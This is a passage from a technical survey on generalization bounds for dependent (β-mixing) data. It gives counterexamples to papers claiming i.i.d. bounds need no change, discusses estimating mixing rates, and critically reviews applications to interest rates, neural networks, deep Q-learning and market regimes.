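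Suppose we pick a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7, both equally likely, and then toss it repeatedly. The β coefficients of this process do not tend to 0, but the tosses are independent once we have picked the coin. An i.i.d. bound therefore holds for the risk under that coin. If a bound fails with probability at most δ in every component of a mixture, it also fails with probability at most δ in the mixture. Shalizi and Kontorovich use this idea to extend PAC guarantees to mixtures of β-mixing processes. To get one sample size for the whole mixture, we need one bound on the β coefficients that holds for every component.

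The table gives the three risks of the rule "always 0" when the sample is long and its last label is 0.

| Process | Marginal risk | Risk within the component | Conditional risk, next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-state chain, switching probability 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Coin with probability 0.3 or 0.7, sample with 30% ones | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Copied fair coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

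### Claims that the i.i.d. bounds need no change

Two papers claim that the usual bounds on the marginal risk hold for dependent data without mixing and with no loss of sample size. The copy process is a counterexample to both claims as printed.

Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, states that for any dependent sequence and any class of classifiers with VC dimension $d$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

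$$R(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\big( d\ln(2en/d) + \ln(2/\delta) \big)}{n}} .$$

The class that contains only "always 0" and "always 1" has VC dimension 1, so the bound's margin is 0.108 at $n$ = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If every label is a copy of one fair coin flip, one of the two rules has an empirical risk of 0 but a true risk of 1/2, so the bound fails on every sample.

The mistake is in the symmetrization. The ghost sample consists of independent observations with the right marginal distributions, and each difference $f(Z'_t) - f(Z_t)$ is symmetric around 0. Lauer concludes that multiplying each difference by its own random sign leaves the distribution of their sum unchanged. This would require the differences to be jointly symmetric, meaning that flipping the signs of any subset leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For the copied coin and "always 0", all the $f(Z_t)$ are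 equal, and the average difference is close to +1/2 or −1/2. With random signs, the average is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.007.

Lauer also proves a Rademacher version, which applies McDiarmid's inequality to dependent observations with its usual constants. To bound the change in the conditional expectation at step $t$, the proof varies the value at position $t$ but keeps the distribution of the later observations conditional on the actual $Z_t$. The resulting bounds depend on $Z_t$, but the proof requires bounds that are known before $Z_t$ is revealed. For the copied coin, the first toss moves the expected average from 1/2 to either 0 or 1. These possible values differ by 1, while the inequality assumes that they differ by at most $1/n$.

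The error matters for the paper's application to robust design, where an engineer chooses a design that satisfies $n$ randomly sampled constraints and wants to know how often it will violate a new one. By Lauer's formula with $d = 1$, about 1,400 dependent samples are enough to keep the violation probability below 10%, except with probability $10^{-9}$. But suppose the samples are all copies of one uniform number between 0 and 1, and we look for the smallest θ that is at least as large as every sample. Then θ equals that number, and the violation probability exceeds 10% with probability 0.9.

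McDonald and Shalizi (2011) make a similar claim for stationary processes. Their margin is the ordinary Rademacher complexity, with the factor 2 included, plus $12M\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. For the two constant rules at $n$ = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.30, so the copied coin again violates the bound on every sample. Requiring ergodicity would not help, because if the label switches with probability one in a million, the bound fails in about 95% of samples, even as $n$ tends to infinity.

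Their proof uses a tangent sequence, whose average estimates the conditional risks $R_{t\mid t-1}(f)$, but treats that average as an estimate of the marginal risk. For the two rules and the copied coin, the expected largest gap between risk and empirical risk is 1/2, but the expression that should bound it equals $1/(2n)$.

The next step assumes that all paths through the tree of exchanges have the same distribution, which would allow the ordinary complexity to replace the sequential one. A footnote in the same paper contains a counterexample to this assumption. For a chain that repeats its label with probability 0.9, the first two values of the tangent sequence agree with probability only 0.5. The binary search sequence shows how much this matters. Its largest gap is 1/2, while the ordinary complexity of the thresholds at $n$ = 10,000 is below 0.05. (That sequence is not stationary, but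 this step of the proof does not use stationarity.)

The concentration inequality as printed also doesn't match the risk bound derived from it. For a quantity bounded by $M$, the inequality gives a margin of order $M\sqrt n$, but the risk bound has $M/\sqrt n$.

Neither paper seems to have been corrected or withdrawn. Shalizi's notebook *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data*, last updated in February 2026, still lists the 2011 paper under an earlier title and mentions no error. The 2026 paper by Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues does assume mixing in its bounds for dependent data.

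## Applying the bounds to data and to neural networks

Every blocked bound contains β(a), whose value is unknown for real data. A user can try to estimate it from the sample, but most published applications compute it from a fitted model or assume a rate.

### Histogram estimates of β

In 2011 McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish gave an estimator of β(k) that needs only one stationary path. The coefficient compares the whole past with the whole future, which no finite sample contains, so they replace each with a window of $m$ values. Dividing the range of each value into $J$ bins puts every window into one of $J^m$ cells. Let $\hat p_{ij}$ be the fraction of times at which the past window lies in cell $i$ and the window $k$ steps later lies in cell $j$, and let $\hat p_i$ and $\hat p_j$ be the separate fractions. In its simplest form, the estimate is

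$$\hat\beta_m(k) = \frac12 \sum_i \sum_j \big| \hat p_{ij} - \hat p_i\, \hat p_j \big| .$$

The estimate of β has two sources of error, the histogram and the finite window. The histogram's bins hide fine detail and its counts fluctuate, while a window of length $m$ misses any dependence that only longer windows would reveal. For a Markov chain, the window error vanishes at $m = 1$. In general, both errors go to 0 if the bins shrink at a suitable rate and $m$ grows more slowly than $\ln n$. But the estimator's finite-sample error bound contains a term of the form μβ(a), so guaranteeing the estimate's accuracy requires already knowing something about β.

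Sampling noise is a more immediate problem. For independent data the true coefficient is 0, but the estimate with $m = 1$ and $J$ equally likely bins is about $0.4(J-1)/\sqrt n$ on average. At $n$ = 10,000 this is 0.036 with ten bins and 0.004 with two. Both are too large to check the Rademacher bound with blocks of 100, which requires β(100) to be below about 0.0005. Longer windows make the error much larger. With $m = 3$ and ten bins, there are a million pairs of cells for 10,000 observations, and the estimate is about 0.99 even if the data are independent.

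More data doesn't help, because the bound requires β(a) to be below a threshold that shrinks like $a/n$, while the noise in the estimate of β(a) shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. In practice one has to estimate β at short gaps and extrapolate to longer ones, which requires an assumption about the form of the decay. The bound that tolerates mismatched blocks is easier to satisfy. With an extra margin of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it requires β(a) below 0.0025 at any sample size, and the noise in a ten-bin estimate falls to that level at about two million observations.

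### The mixing time of a Markov chain

For a chain with finitely many states, one can estimate the mixing time instead. Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári showed in 2015 how to do this from a single path when the chain is reversible, meaning that its stationary version looks the same run backwards. They count the transitions, estimate the transition matrix, and compute its spectral gap γ, which is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than 1. If $\pi_{\min}$ is the stationary probability of the rarest state, then

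$$\Big(\frac1\gamma - 1\Big) \ln 2 \;\le\; t_{\text{mix}} \;\le\; \frac1\gamma \ln\frac{4}{\pi_{\min}} .$$

A later version with David Levin and Yuval Peres shows that a path of about $1/(\gamma\pi_{\min})$ steps, up to logarithms, is enough to estimate γ to within a constant factor. In 2019, Wolfer and Kontorovich extended the approach to non-reversible chains. They replace γ with the pseudo-spectral gap, the largest value over $k$ of the spectral gap of $(P^*)^k P^k$ divided by $k$. Here $P$ is the transition matrix and $P^*$ is the matrix of the reversed chain. Both groups also construct confidence intervals from the data alone.

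The required path length is proportional to $1/\gamma$, so, as Maurer points out, these methods need a sample whose size depends on the unknown mixing time. For the switching label with $p = 0.005$, a sample of 10,000 contains about 50 switches, give or take 7, which is enough to estimate the mixing time of 69 steps to within about 14%. If $p$ is one in a million, the sample usually contains no switches. We can then conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.0003, so the mixing time is at least about 1,150 steps, but the data give no upper limit.

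When the sample is long enough, having to estimate the rate loosens the bound only slightly. Suppose 100,000 observations of the symmetric two-state chain contain 500 switches. With 99% confidence, $p$ is at least 0.0045 and λ is at most 0.991. If we allocate 0.01 of δ = 0.05 to this step, the smallest confidence term is 0.20, compared with 0.18 when we know that λ = 0.99. But the calculation assumes we know that the process is a symmetric two-state chain.

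### What one path cannot show

Without such knowledge, data can show that β is large but never that it is small. For example, suppose a process repeatedly tosses one of two coins, which show 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7, and switches coins with probability one in a million at each step. A sample of 10,000 tosses comes from a single coin with probability 0.99, and then looks exactly like independent data. Yet β is close to 0.49 at a gap of 10,000 steps, and the empirical risk of "always 0" is about 0.3 or 0.7, while its true risk is 1/2.

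The confidence intervals for finite chains avoid this problem because they require a complete list of the states. If the path has not visited a state on the list, the interval stays wide. In the example, the observations don't include which coin is in use, so the observed process is not a Markov chain on the listed states.

Binning can also hide dependence. A histogram of the coin-driven autoregression records only the first few binary digits of each value, so at longer gaps the estimate with $m = 1$ converges to 0, although β is 1. The estimator therefore needs the assumption that the data have a density. Maurer writes that for continuous state spaces in general, we are limited to "educated guesses" about the mixing time.

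### Forecasting interest rates

McDonald and colleagues computed a bound for daily changes in the logarithm of the interest rate on ten-year US Treasury bonds from January 1962 to August 2010. They capped the squared error at 0.05 and divided the 12,150 observations into blocks of 7, which gives 867 blocks in each half. For a first-order autoregression, the bound on the risk at 95% confidence is 0.0079.

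The bound of 0.0079 is below the cap, so it is not vacuous, but it is still large. A squared error of that size corresponds to a forecast miss of about 9%, and the rate moved that much in one day only three times in 48 years. The confidence term alone is at least 0.0075, so the training error and the complexity term together contribute at most 0.0004. McDonald and colleagues describe the results as fairly insensitive to the cap, but the confidence term is proportional to it.

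They also used the bound to choose how many past values the model should include. The only restriction on the coefficients is that the fitted model must be stationary, which confines them to a bounded region. For order $p$, the convex hull of this region has $p+1$ corners. A linear function reaches its maximum over the hull at a corner, so the complexity term involves only $\ln(p+1)$ and the size of the corners. For order 2, the region is a triangle with corners (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (0, 1).

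The bound was smallest at order 1, whereas Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a standard rule that adds a fixed penalty for each coefficient, selected order 36. McDonald and colleagues conclude that AIC overfits dramatically. The bound doesn't establish this, because a model with a larger upper limit on its risk need not have a larger risk. The bound's penalty also rises steeply, since the coefficients at the corners grow exponentially with the order and reach 252 at order 10. Comparing orders also requires bounds that hold for all of them at once, so each bound needs a smaller δ.

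McDonald and colleagues took the mixing coefficient from a long Gaussian autoregression fitted to the same data. The guarantee requires $4 \times 866 \times \beta(7)$ to be below 0.05, so β(7) must be below 0.000015. A Gaussian autoregression can satisfy this if daily changes are nearly uncorrelated. But they note that the variance of the series visibly changes over time, which is why forecasters usually prefer models with changing variance. If turbulent days cluster over weeks, the squares of the changes depend on each other across a gap of 7, and β includes that dependence. The fitted model rules it out by assuming constant noise variance. The true β(7) is therefore probably far above the limit, in which case the 95% guarantee does not hold.

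### Models stored in a fixed number of bits

The simulated autoregression of Metakalard and colleagues does not have this problem, because its mixing rate follows from its known coefficient of 0.5. Their best bound on the squared error was 1.69, with a largest possible loss of 36. They cite the histogram method as the source of β. At a spacing of 17, the bound requires β below about 0.000004, but a histogram of their 200,000 observations has a noise level of at least 0.0009. Their value of β must therefore rest on something more, such as an extrapolated rate or a longer simulation.

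The spacing is also one step too short. Each training example is a pair, the previous value and the current one, so examples 17 steps apart are separated by a gap of only 16. At that gap the mixing term is about 0.057, which exceeds δ = 0.05. A spacing of 21 brings the mixing term below δ and makes the guarantee valid, but the reported bound of 1.77 is still above the risk of always predicting 0. The margins in the paper's table do not quite add up to the totals, but recomputing the bound from the theorem supports the totals.

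The second example is a system that switches at random between three linear rules, with 80,000 observations. The learner does not see which rule is active, which makes fitting the 12 parameters a hard optimization problem, so engineers use heuristics. A uniform bound suits this case because it holds for whatever model the heuristic returns. With 32 bits per parameter, using blocks of 21 gives a margin of 19.2, and using spaced points gives 10.4. An earlier Rademacher bound for switched systems gives 27.8.

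All three are below 36, the largest possible loss. But Metakalard and colleagues clip the outputs to between −3 and 3, so we know without any data that always predicting 0 has a loss of at most 9. They also did not estimate β for this system and set δ′ to 0.01 by hand. For blocks and δ = 0.05, that amounts to assuming that β(21) is at most about 0.00001.

### Temporal networks at equal effective sample size

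Gahtan and Bronstein argue that comparisons between weakly and strongly dependent data should hold the effective sample size fixed instead of the length. They simulated Gaussian autoregressions with coefficients $\rho$ of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and chose each length $n$ so that the effective sample size, $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, matched a target. They then trained temporal convolutional networks with 2 to 8 layers to predict the next value, in 288 runs, and measured the difference between test and training error.

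At an effective size of 2,000, the average difference was 0.074 for ρ = 0.2 and 0.018 for ρ = 0.8. Gahtan and Bronstein conclude that stronger dependence can improve generalization when the amount of information is the same.

A simpler explanation is that the factor $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ is the right correction for the mean of the series but not for prediction risk. As shown earlier, a fitted linear autoregression has an excess prediction risk of σ²/n whatever its coefficient is. To equalize the effective sizes, Gahtan and Bronstein used 18,000 observations at ρ = 0.8 and 3,000 at ρ = 0.2. Six times as much useful data should reduce the difference about sixfold, and the observed reduction is about fourfold.

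The evidence is also weaker than reported. Each average comes from 12 runs, with standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.036. These figures give a p-value of about 0.04 and a standardized difference of about 0.9, whereas the paper reports a p-value below 0.001 and a standardized difference of 1.5. Training ended when the test error stopped improving, so the test data influenced the networks and the measured differences are probably too small.

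Their theorem assumes geometric β-mixing and gives a rate of $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ for a fixed architecture. The curves they plot from it, though far above the measured differences, are not valid guarantees:

- The theorem requires a limit on the size of every input window. They use $\sqrt{32}$ standard deviations, which is only the typical size of a window of 32 values, and many Gaussian windows exceed it.
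- It also requires limits on the weights that someone fixes before training, but they compute them from the trained networks.
- It covers the average loss on the retained, widely spaced examples. The networks trained on all the examples, and the measured differences use the loss on all of them.

When the experiment was repeated on electrocardiograms, the difference between test and training error shrank like $n^{-0.79}$. Nobody knows the mixing rate of those recordings, so any bound for them depends on an assumed rate.

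### Over-parametrized networks and gradient descent

Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, analyse a network that gradient descent actually produces, not an exact minimizer of the training error. They assume geometric β-mixing and a test point independent of the sample. If the true regression function has smoothness $p$ (roughly, $p$ bounded derivatives) and $d$ inputs, the expected squared distance between the network and that function is of order

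$$n^{-\frac{2p}{2p+d} + \varepsilon}$$

for any ε > 0. Apart from ε, this is the best possible rate for independent data. If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension $d^*$ inside the larger space, $d^*$ replaces $d$.

Dependence disappears from the rate because observations only need to be spaced by a power of $\ln n$ to be nearly independent, and $n^\varepsilon$ eventually exceeds any such power. With ε = 0.1, however, $n^\varepsilon$ overtakes $(\ln n)^2$ only when $n$ is about $10^{39}$. The same argument covers mixing coefficients that decay like $e^{-ck^\gamma}$ with γ < 1.

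The network consists of many small subnetworks side by side, and its output is a weighted sum of their outputs. The output weights start at 0 and the inner weights at random values. With enough subnetworks, some start close to a good approximation of the target, and gradient descent only has to find the right output weights for them. Kohler and colleagues prove that a number of subnetworks polynomial in $n$ is enough, but for one input and $p = 1$, their condition requires more than $n^{106}$. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it yields no numerical bound, and they report no experiments.

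### Deep Q-learning

Halgryn and colleagues treat deep Q-learning as a series of regressions for the long-term value of each action, fitted to small batches of stored experience, and assume that each batch is geometrically τ-mixing. If the relevant functions have smoothness $s$ and depend on $d$ variables, the statistical error after many rounds is of order

$$n^{-\frac{s}{2s+2d}} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad n^{-\frac{s}{2s+d}}$$

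for independent data, up to logarithms, where $n$ is the batch size. At $s = 2$ and $d = 4$ the exponents are 1/6 and 1/4, so halving the error takes 64 times as many observations instead of 16 times.

The rate of Halgryn and colleagues has a slower exponent than the i.i.d. rate because their bound contains the square of the logarithm of the covering number. If the logarithm were not squared, the same calculation would give the i.i.d. exponent. They attribute the slower rate to a smaller effective sample size, but the effective size in their proof is $n/\ln n$, which can change the rate only by logarithmic factors. The theorem of Kohler and colleagues suggests that a single regression can achieve the i.i.d. exponent under geometric β-mixing, so the slower exponent may be an artifact of the proof.

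The bound is also far from useful in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, which determines how much future rewards count, it multiplies the statistical error by 10,000, while two values can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward. Even if we set every unspecified constant to 1 and ignore logarithms, with $s = 2$ and $d = 4$ each batch needs about 16 billion observations before the bound falls below that maximum difference.

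Unusually, Halgryn and colleagues examined their mixing assumption in experiments. In three standard test environments, they compared the distribution of future observations after similar recent histories with the overall distribution. Dependence decayed roughly exponentially in two environments, but much more slowly in CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Within batches, the decay looked exponential in all three. This comparison is a stand-in for τ and does not bound it from above. The theory also requires batches that have no duplicates and stay in time order, whereas standard deep Q-learning samples with replacement.

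### Calm and crisis regimes

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* models data that alternate between a calm and a crisis regime according to a two-state Markov chain. Let $w$ be the share of crisis days in the training data and $p$ the probability that a crisis day follows a calm one. If today is calm, a predictor's risk tomorrow differs from its risk on the training mixture by

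$$(p - w)\,\big( R_{\text{crisis}}(f) - R_{\text{calm}}(f) \big) .$$

The bound adds a penalty for this difference to a blocked Rademacher bound. The chain has spectral gap $g = p + p_{\text{exit}}$ when $g \le 1$, where $p_{\text{exit}}$ is the probability of leaving a crisis. β(k) is at most $C(1-g)^k$, where $C$ is 1 over the stationary probability of the rarer regime. Blocks of length $\ln(nC)/g$ then make β at most $1/n$, and the rate is again $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$.

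If $p = 0.01$ and $p_{\text{exit}} = 0.03$, eight years of trading (about 2,000 days) give 8 blocks of 225 days. The confidence term is then 1.44, which is larger than the loss can ever be, since the loss never exceeds 1. The paper reports no value of the full bound. Also, the mixing rate describes the regimes, and it applies to the observations only if nothing else makes one day depend on another.

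The experiments use ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. A hidden Markov model labels each day as calm or crisis. Five kinds of classifier learn from eight years of data to predict whether the index will rise the next day, and are tested on the following two years. Across 84 such windows, the penalty has a rank correlation of 0.73 with the realized change in risk when it is computed from the share of crisis days that later occurred, but only 0.08 when it is computed from the training data alone. The author concludes that the penalty can explain failures afterwards but cannot predict them.

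Neither correlation is strong evidence. By construction, the realized change in risk is the change in the crisis share multiplied by the difference between the two risks. The penalty multiplies the same change in share by a nearly constant factor of about 0.93, so the penalty and the realized change would correlate whatever the markets did. The training-only version uses $p$, the chance of a crisis tomorrow, as its forecast of the crisis share over the next two years. With the probabilities above, $p$ is 0.01, but the expected share over two years is about 0.24. A more accurate forecast might improve this version's results.

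### What a user has to supply

To get a valid number from the blocked Rademacher bound, a user needs the following.

1. A largest loss $M$, fixed before looking at the data. Capping the loss is allowed, but the guarantee then covers only the capped loss.
2. A reason to believe that the process is stationary and will remain so, or a bound on how much the risks can change.
3. A class of predictors fixed in advance, with a bound on its complexity. Anyone who chooses the class or its weight limits after seeing the data must divide δ among the alternatives.
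4. An upper bound on β at the gap that remains after subtracting the predictor's memory. If the bound comes from data, its own chance of error counts towards δ.
5. A block length for which the mixing term is smaller than δ.

The fourth input is the hardest to obtain. The table shows how each application supplied it and what number came out.

| Application | Source of the mixing rate | Bound on the risk | Largest loss |
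|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury rates, McDonald and colleagues | fitted Gaussian model | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| Simulated autoregression, Metakalard and colleagues | estimated, and known from theory | 1.77 | 36 |
| Switched system, Metakalard and colleagues | none, δ′ set by hand | above 10.4 | 36 |
| Temporal networks, Gahtan and Bronstein | known for the simulated series | only curves far above the measured gaps | set by clipping |
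| Gradient descent, Kohler and colleagues | assumed | none | unbounded |
| Deep Q-learning, Halgryn and colleagues | assumed, with a partial check | none | set by the rewards |
| Stock indices, *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty* | fitted regime model | none | 1 |

The two applications to financial data rely on an untested assumption that the series or the regimes are stationary over decades. McDonald and colleagues also chose their cap knowing that no squared daily change had exceeded 0.034. In the table, only the 1.77 is both below the largest loss and based on a mixing rate known to be correct, and it is for simulated data.
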